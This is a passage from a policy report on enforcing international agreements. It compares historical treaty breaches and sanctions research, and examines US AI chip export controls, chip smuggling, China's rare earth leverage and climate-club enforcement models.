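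The protocol's members discussed the findings at their annual meetings but never formally found China in breach. China's government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected foam factories, closed illegal workshops and prosecuted offenders. In a 2021 follow-up, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly the level of 2008–2012. Park and colleagues reported the same year that eastern China's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average. Old and new foam still holds CFC-11 that will leak out for decades, and Park and colleagues put the extra amount in eastern China at up to 112,000 tonnes. But they think the world has probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

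China had little reason to resist because the offenders were apparently small private firms saving money on foam, and the state gained almost nothing from their cheating. The scientists could take measurements without China's permission and continued to do so during the crackdown, so everyone could see whether it had worked.

### How the cases compare

| Case | From breach to public exposure | Main response | Compliance restored? |
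|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 10 years | Embargo, inspections without normal limits | Yes |
| North Korea | Under a year after inspections began | A deal, then sanctions after the first test | No |
| Iran after 2015 | None, since Iran acted openly from 2019 | UN sanctions, bombing | No |
| INF Treaty | About 6 years | Blacklisting, then withdrawal | No |
| New START | None, since Russia announced it | Withholding data in return | No |
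| Syria after 2013 | Days for the attacks, about 2 years to name a culprit | Missile strikes, loss of voting rights | Only after the government fell |
| Soviet biological program | About 17 years to an official admission | Private pressure | Partly |
| CFC-11 | 5 to 6 years | Publicity, then a Chinese crackdown | Yes |

These delays give a rough idea of q, the yearly chance of discovery in the model. If q is the same every year, discovery takes 1/q years on average, so waits of 6, 10 and 17 years would correspond to chances of about 17, 10 and 6 percent. With d at 0.95, deterring cheating takes a chance of about 5 percent when T is 5, which even the lowest of these just exceeds, but 47 percent when T is 21, which is far above the highest. A few cases are a weak basis for this estimate, and it is probably too high because the sample contains only cheating that others caught.

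Better detection would not have helped in every case. North Korea in 2003, Iran from 2019 and Russia in 2023 broke their commitments openly, presumably having decided that they could bear the consequences. Each could expect at least one permanent member of the Security Council to block or soften the penalties, and Russia, as a permanent member, could do so itself.

Proof of a violation nearly always produced some response, but full compliance returned only in Iraq, after a military defeat, and in China, where the government had little to lose by enforcing the ban. Elsewhere the offender valued the weapon highly and had a veto or was protected by a country that did. Soviet conduct improved when the leadership was changing, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Syria opened up when its government fell. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of outside pressure from that of political change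 at home, but none shows a secure government giving up a weapon it badly wanted because of penalties alone.

Some responses also removed restraints that were still working. North Korea's plutonium plants stayed shut until the oil shipments stopped. Until the bombing started, the IAEA knew how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had. When the United States left the INF Treaty over one type of Russian missile, it released Russia from the ban on all the other missiles the treaty covered.

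## Do sanctions and export controls change behavior?

Scholars have counted hundreds of cases in which one government put economic pressure on another, a much broader test than eight broken agreements. Most involve sanctions, which are economic or diplomatic penalties meant to change or punish a state's conduct. Governments also use export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or require a license for it.

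Whether sanctions and export controls work depends on what a government wants from them. A boycott of Iranian oil puts pressure on Iran's leaders to stop enriching uranium, and it may deter other governments from starting. A ban on selling Iran centrifuge parts slows enrichment even if its leaders never change their minds.

### How often the target gives in

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 204 episodes since the First World War. The team scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. If a government got everything it wanted but sanctions contributed little, the episode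 scores 4 × 2, or 8, and counts as a failure. By this measure sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time, but the rate varied with the goal.

| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's armed forces | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |

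Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reexamined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more convincing reason to concede. He accepted only 5, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases. Of the other 35, he concluded that force had decided 18 and that the target had never conceded in 8, while 6 were ordinary trade disputes and the evidence on 3 was unclear.

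Elliott replied in 1998 that *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* had asked whether sanctions helped, often alongside other kinds of pressure, and had never presented them as a substitute for war. Much of the gap between the book's 34 percent success rate and Pape's 4 percent comes from this difference. Pape's question, whether sanctions can work without force, matters more for two nuclear-armed blocs, since neither can safely use force against the other. But his test doesn't count sanctions as a success when they work together with a military threat. Iraq gave up its nuclear program after losing the 1991 war and while under an embargo, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

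The newer Global Sanctions Data Base is much larger. Its first release, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues published in 2020, lists 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, and later releases list more than 1,300. It shows the success rate rising until 1995 and falling since. It can't settle the dispute between Pape and Elliott, however, because its coders judged success largely from official statements and press reports, which can show that a government got what it wanted but are a poor guide to why.

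### Threats that worked

All these counts have a selection problem. As Downs pointed out about treaty penalties, a threat that works never has to be carried out, so it never enters the record. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries. Thirty give in before any sanctions are imposed, and the government drops its threats against ten. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of those give in. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 33 percent (20 of 60), although 50 of the 100 threats worked.

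Daniel Drezner studied American disputes with other countries over trade, labor and the environment in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). A large share ended after the United States threatened sanctions but before it imposed any, and those disputes produced bigger concessions than the ones in which it imposed sanctions.

The recorded success rate can also be too high, because the records leave out failed threats that governments don't carry out. If only five of the 100 countries had given in to the threat and the government had dropped it against another 35, the true success rate would be 25 percent, lower than the recorded rate.

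Deterrence is even harder to observe. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) argues that American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons program already under way, but have discouraged countries from starting one since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible. Countries that depended heavily on the United States did not start programs, and sanctions failed against the countries that did start them because most were already isolated. This argument fits the decline in new programs well, although the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could also explain part of it.

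The selection problem gives some reason to hope that the threat of penalties will deter breaches of an agreement between blocs, but much less that imposing them will reverse one. A government that breaks the agreement knowing the penalty has already decided that it can tolerate it, so the low success rates of imposed sanctions are the better guide after a breach.

### What the United States withholds from China

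The American export controls are an attempt to deny China advanced AI chips, not a response to a breach, since China never promised to do without these chips.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, introduced the rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Its stated aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls therefore cover finished chips, servers that contain them, and the machines, software and know-how for making the chips.

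BIS judges chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The main limit is 4,800. The H100, which many companies used to train AI models in 2023 and 2024, scores about 16,000. Its maker, Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded by designing the H20, a weaker chip for China that the rules did not cover.

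These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains. If a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and asks a Taiwanese factory to make it, the factory needs an American license because it uses American machines and software, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines,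 restrict sales under their own laws.

### From licensed sales to a new rule

In April 2025 the Commerce Department also required export licenses for the H20 chip. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell a much better chip, the H200, which is an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers. The conditions set in January 2026 capped sales to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and imposed a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

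China let in very few H200s. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. The United States had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but China required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. In the previous quarter it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China.

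Chinese companies had meanwhile begun renting chips they could not buy. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia imported large numbers of the chips and rented them remotely to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented chips would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

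On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a license if a data center anywhere will use them to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about the computing power of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

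The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a foreign data center starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit, its operator needs a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license too, with an exception for American companies. But Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States and use foreign data centers to run systems that recommend videos or products.

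The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill that would have given it authority to regulate that service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says its 2023 rules already banned such rentals.

Congress may tighten export controls further. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The three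 bills have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

### How many chips get through

Export controls deny a country technology only to the extent that they keep the goods out, and smuggling has been extensive. Epoch AI, a research group, has a median estimate that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all China's AI compute. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

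Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believed smugglers had diverted in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that might be wrong and chips that might never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling had been detected, most likely about a quarter. It repeated the calculation many times with randomly drawn values and got a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

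Its other calculation used estimates of how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many chips each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two results, giving more weight to the one based on diversion.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

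These are medians, so the yearly figures do not add up exactly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the earliest estimate. It put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, many of them older and weaker than the H100. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, and Epoch AI's calculation from the dealers' side both built on that work, so the agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

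Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's data centers. American authorities began investigating in 2024, but the missing chips may not have gone to China. Epoch AI's detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

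Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

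The other big case involves servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (Fortune, 2026), but they did not charge the company. The contractor pleaded guilty in October. According to the indictment, he had helped set up dummy servers to fool a Commerce Department inspector after the real ones had left (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder pleaded not guilty (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*).

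In October the FBI arrested the owner of a California company over another $300 million of servers, a month after Taiwan indicted nine people for illegal chip exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Prison sentences can be light. In June a federal court gave a Chinese national a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

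Smuggling continues because it can be profitable even when many shipments are seized, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI puts the price of smuggled chips in China at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler buys each shipment of servers for $1 million, sells it for $1.5 million, and loses one shipment in four to the authorities. The average shipment then brings in 0.75 × $1.5 million, or $1.125 million, for a profit of $125,000. At double the manufacturer's price, the profit is $500,000. Actual losses are probably lower, since investigators often discover a shipment long after it has arrived. Deterrence therefore has to come from fines and prison, but CNAS found that the likely profits from just three smuggling cases were more than twice BIS's annual spending on enforcement.

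China does nothing to help stop chip smuggling, since reselling the chips there is legal. In the CFC-11 case the Chinese government closed the illegal workshops itself, but the United States has to police the chip trade even though the buyers are beyond its reach. American policy has also not always been consistent. The Justice Department announced one of its smuggling cases on the same day that Trump approved H200 sales (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026).

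### Slower, or more self-reliant?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips are a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's, which would mean China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is a small share for the second-largest economy, and export controls are presumably one reason for it.

Chinese chips have not replaced the Western chips that export controls restrict. CNAS could identify the hardware used for 22 notable AI models that Chinese developers had built by 2025, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI argues that restrictions on chipmaking equipment make large-scale chip production in China more expensive, and that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

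Opponents reply that export controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to hold back. A former congressman makes this case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026). In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to protect American rocket technology. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, and American companies lost business. Now the Chinese company Huawei is selling more AI chips, with 572,000 shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

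China's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports part of this argument. Chinese companies wanted the chips and Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing held them back to make room for domestic products. A government that has had its supply cut off may well prefer worse chips that other countries can't withhold. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said in a Bloomberg report, republished by The Business Times, that China's priority is to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, and that its timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed".

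Some of this would have happened anyway, since Beijing adopted a plan in 2015, seven years before the controls, to make more of its own chips. Huawei's sales figures are also hard to interpret because they count chips rather than computing power, and because import restrictions removed much of the competition. According to UNN's *China's rare earth magnet exports to the EU rose by almost 60%*, the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics thinks the controls made it harder for China to build a chip industry but did little to help the United States in the AI race.

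Investors seem to have expected the November rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after it came out, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent, while those of China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9 percent.

Both readings are probably right, over different periods. The controls raise costs and delay Chinese developers now, but each year of controls gives China more reason to build an industry that later controls can't affect. The threat to withhold chips will therefore be less useful for enforcing an AI agreement as China needs them less. The controls also include no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted, so they give its government no reason to change its conduct.

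### China's answer

China also controls materials that other countries need. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and more than 90 percent of its rare earth magnets. Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as electric cars, aircraft engines and radars.

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider US chip controls (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths to any country. The resulting shortages halted parts of the car industry and gave China "enormous leverage" in trade talks, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth exports jump in November after Xi-Trump meeting* (2025).

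In October 2025 China adopted rules much like the American ones, covering foreign companies that use Chinese rare earth materials or equipment. China would deny licenses to foreign arms makers and decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with military uses, according to Asia Financial's *China Curbs Rare Earth Exports to Defence Firms, Chipmakers* (2025).

Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules and the minerals ban for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. So the threat to withhold minerals led Washington to suspend an export control within weeks of issuing it.

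China kept the April licensing system, however, and American supplies have not fully recovered. Magnet shipments to the United States averaged 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 586 from 2022 to 2024, according to The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). White House staff thought China was not keeping its side of the deal, but Trump and other senior officials were reluctant to press the matter. The American trade representative called China's compliance "not perfect".

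Buyers are also paying more. In the first ten months of 2026, China's rare earth exports to all countries fell by 8.7 percent in volume but rose by 46.4 percent in value, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose by about 60 percent, though part of the increase may come from a shift toward more expensive products.

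Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months at their September 2026 summit in Washington, while American officials were still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The truce and the pause on China's October 2025 rare earth controls now both run to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

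Under a tacit understanding, Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals. The November chip rule strained that understanding. China's government complained that the rule violated the two leaders' agreement and warned of countermeasures. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen summit left the chip dispute unresolved.

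Five days later, China extended its pause on the minerals ban to 27 January. China still prohibits sales of the minerals to the American armed forces, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China again reserved the right to respond.

### When the punisher has to bear the reply

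In the payoff table, a penalty deters if it takes away more than the cheater gains. That condition leaves out the government imposing the penalty, which has to be willing to go through with it. Let G be what the punisher gains by imposing the penalty, C what it loses in trade, L what it would lose if the target retaliates, and p the chance that the target does so. Punishing is worthwhile only if

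G > C + p × L

If G is 3, C is 1 and L is 5, the punisher should act only if the chance of retaliation is below 40 percent.

American officials learned from the shortages of 2025 how large L could be. The Trump administration had delayed acting against Megaspeed, and Trump defended the delay by saying the alternative could have been "a blow-up with China", according to Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026). The Commerce Department had also resisted the rule on rented chips for some time, until other senior officials prevailed. Some of those officials thought China would not respond before Trump's visit to Shenzhen, which in the model means they judged p to be low.

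China faces a similar tradeoff. Cutting off minerals again would end the truce and give other countries more reason to pay for their own mines and magnet factories, which are expected to take years to build. These risks may be why Beijing answered the November rule with warnings and a longer pause.

Both sides can reduce L in advance, and are trying to. A government that wanted to punish a breach of an AI agreement by withholding chips would need stocks of magnets and minerals, or another supplier, before the breach. If it started looking only afterwards, it would probably face the same choice as Washington did in October 2025, and might well decide the same way.

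## How do groups of countries punish together?

Every member of a group gains when an offender returns to compliance, but each would rather leave the punishment to the others. Suppose a country breaks an agreement that is worth 3 points to each of ten others. Punishing it would restore the agreement, but the punishers would lose 20 points through reduced trade and retaliation. The group would gain 30 points and lose 20, but no country will act alone, because it would lose 20 to gain 3. If all ten share the loss, each loses 2 and comes out 1 ahead. But any one of them would keep the full 3 if the other nine did the punishing without it.

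Countries are tempted to free-ride on enforcing an agreement, just as they are tempted to free-ride on the agreement itself. Scholars call this a second-order problem. Yang points out that it has no natural end. The group could punish members that fail to punish, but somebody would have to do that too. Rewards are easier to organize because a group can collect money in advance and pay it out later. An embargo cannot be set aside like this, because it exists only once members stop trading. Governments could give a common body control of their tariffs before any breach occurs, but few would give up that much power.

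### Why valuable agreements attract few members

An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so it can survive without an outside authority to enforce it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share an environmental resource.

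*Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth b to every country, including the one that makes it. If b is below 10, no country cuts on its own.

If all s members of a group cut, each gets b × s − 10, so cutting is worthwhile only if s is at least 10/b. At that minimum size, nobody leaves, because one departure would make cutting pointless for the rest and the group would collapse. In a larger group, a member can leave, save 10, lose only b, and still benefit from everyone else's cuts. The group therefore shrinks to the minimum.

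| Value of each cut to every country (b) | Members | Total gain if all ten cut | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 120 | 60 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, all ten countries join, but there is almost nothing to gain. The two-member group in the first row does more good, though it achieves only a fifth of the possible gain.

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reaches much the same result for countries that deal with each other year after year. The punishment is the one described earlier for two blocs, in which the offender complies for a round while the others do not. Each punisher gets b, the value of the offender's lone cut, from punishing and 10b − 10 from forgiving. When b is 1.1, punishing gives each 1.1 and forgiving gives 1, so the threat is credible. When b is 6, punishing gives each 6 and forgiving gives 50,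 so the offender knows they will forgive.

With only two countries, forgiving is worth 2b − 10, which is always less than b, so they can always make the threat credible if they care enough about the future. The largest group that can do so ranges from two countries to 150 or more, depending on the problem. This is one reason to prefer an agreement between two blocs to one among dozens of countries that each decide for themselves, but only if each bloc acts as a single country.

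Barrett also argues that if a group's threats are strong enough to stop members from leaving, they also stop members from cheating, because the worst a cheater can do is behave as if it had left. McEvoy and Stranlund object that this assumes members can see what the others are doing. In their model, members pay for an inspectorate that can fine cheaters. The expense makes fewer agreements worthwhile, but those that form have more members, because it takes more of them to cover the cost.

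### Making it expensive to stay out

All these punishments withdraw cooperation on the problem itself. A group can also withhold something unrelated, such as trade. In another 1997 paper, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett showed that a credible threat to ban trade with outsiders can sustain full cooperation.

Suppose a country loses 4 points on balance by joining, and loses 1 point for every member that refuses to trade with it if it stays out. It will stay out if three others have joined, but join if five have. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. The outcome is stable if nobody joins or if everybody does, so the difficulty is getting past the tipping point.

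Many treaties help with this through a clause that delays their effect until a minimum number of countries have ratified. If the minimum here is six, no country has to give up 4 points to belong to a group of two, and once the treaty is in force every outsider faces a loss of at least 6. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, find that countries tempted to free-ride may still choose to bind themselves with such a clause, although some countries may remain outside.

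The best-known estimate of what joint punishment could achieve comes from *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), which divides the world into 15 regions. Club members keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each region joins if it expects to be richer inside the club, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids and the effects on trade.

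| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |
| $100 | 10%, the highest tested | Fewer than 15 |

With a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had no tariff on outsiders. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. That includes $36.7 billion from charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders, which would disappear if everyone joined. Even without that money, the United States would gain $7.4 billion by joining, because it would avoid the tariffs on its own exports.

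At $100 a ton the club collapses because members have to cut emissions by 72 percent, compared with 18 percent at $25. Each further cut costs more than the last, but the tariff is no higher. Many regions would rather pay the tariff, and with few members the tariff affects little trade. Downs and colleagues also found in their tariff model that deeper cuts needed heavier punishment.

Nordhaus makes two generous assumptions. The first is that outsiders do not retaliate, because a new treaty has forbidden it. The second is that a small tariff makes the country that imposes it richer, by forcing foreign sellers to lower their prices. In his model, an American tariff of 1 percent on Chinese goods raises American national income by 0.1 percent. Every member therefore wants to punish, so the second-order problem never arises. Real tariffs may not work like this. Several studies of the American tariffs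 of 2018 found that American buyers bore nearly all of the cost.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, relax the first assumption and let outsiders retaliate. Like Nordhaus, they have members choose penalties that benefit themselves. A club that starts with the European Union and the United States can still get every country to join, up to a carbon price of $53 a ton. If China is also a founding member, the limit rises to $89. The choice of founders matters a great deal because members with larger markets can impose larger penalties. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, are less optimistic, finding that a threatened embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differ.

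### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals, is the closest thing to a successful club. About two dozen countries signed it, and every country has since joined. It could take effect only when at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. *Article 4* of the treaty, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to ban products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

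A country outside the treaty can be exempted from the ban if it shows that it is meeting the treaty's limits, so the ban penalizes countries more for exceeding the limits than for not signing. A member that rejects a later amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals the amendment covers, which gives members a reason to accept stricter terms. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged this not feasible, and members never adopted it.

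From 1990, a fund paid for by rich members also covered poorer countries' costs of switching, and by July 2007 it had collected $2.27 billion, according to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. India had planned to expand its production and at first refused to join. It agreed to join in 1992 as its export market shrank and payments came on offer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The fund also made the threat of punishment easier to defend. Without it, punishing a poor country for refusing to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused would have looked like bullying.

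Barrett thinks other governments believed the threat of a trade ban because carrying it out served the members' own interests. If members had cut production and kept trading with outsiders, factories would have moved to countries without limits, and the members would have lost both the industry and much of the protection for the ozone layer. Barrett adds that members never had to impose the ban, but it was already in force against India while India hesitated, so this seems true only in the sense that no country held out for long.

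The threat also worked on a member. When Russia announced in the mid-1990s that it would miss its deadline, the others hinted that they might restrict trade with it. Barrett credits this with bringing Russia back into compliance. Foreign aid for closing its factories presumably also helped.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, offenders could avoid punishment, and punishing them could hurt other members. A country that emitted too much in the first period had to make up the excess, plus another 30 percent of it, in the next. But the next period's limit needed that country's consent, so it could demand a limit high enough to cancel the penalty, or miss the target again. Members could also bar an offender from selling emission permits, but barring a big seller would raise the price for every member that needed to buy them.

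The Montreal Protocol may have been an unusually easy case. Barrett argues that every industrial country gained so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals, relative to the cost, that each would have done it alone. The treaty still had to draw in poorer countries and stop production from moving there. DuPont, a leading American producer, was also well placed to sell the substitutes. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that the industry opposed the treaty until the day governments signed it, and only then began to look seriously at alternatives. If so, the treaty created some of the support that later made it look easy.

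### When the group withholds goods

Cutting off trade with outsiders protected Montreal Protocol members' own producers, but members of an export-control group have an incentive to keep selling. When one member stops selling to a target, its producers lose the business, and the remaining sellers can charge more. Leakage, the supply of restricted goods by countries or traders outside the restriction, therefore becomes more profitable as others comply more fully.

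During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which started work in Paris in 1950. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish, but any member could generally veto another member's sale of an item on the common list.

From 1982 to 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that needed no approval. At the end of 1985 an employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale wrote to CoCom, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denials until the US government pressed the matter in 1987.

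American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the parent company's two top executives resigned. Congress went further in 1988, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barring the parent companies from most government contracts. Norwegian police found that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment, but those sales caused much less outcry.

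The United States imposed the punishment for breaking CoCom's rule. It could do so because the Toshiba group sold far more in America than it could hope to sell to Moscow, and because Washington cared enough about submarines to act alone. Yang expects enforcement to happen only this way, when one party has so much at stake that its own gain makes punishing worthwhile.

CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, but each member decides for itself what to license. CoCom's unanimity rule let any member block a sale, but Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales. They report some of the sales they refuse, and they report it if they approve a sale that another member has recently refused. Adding an item to the lists takes consensus,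 so a single member can block a new restriction.

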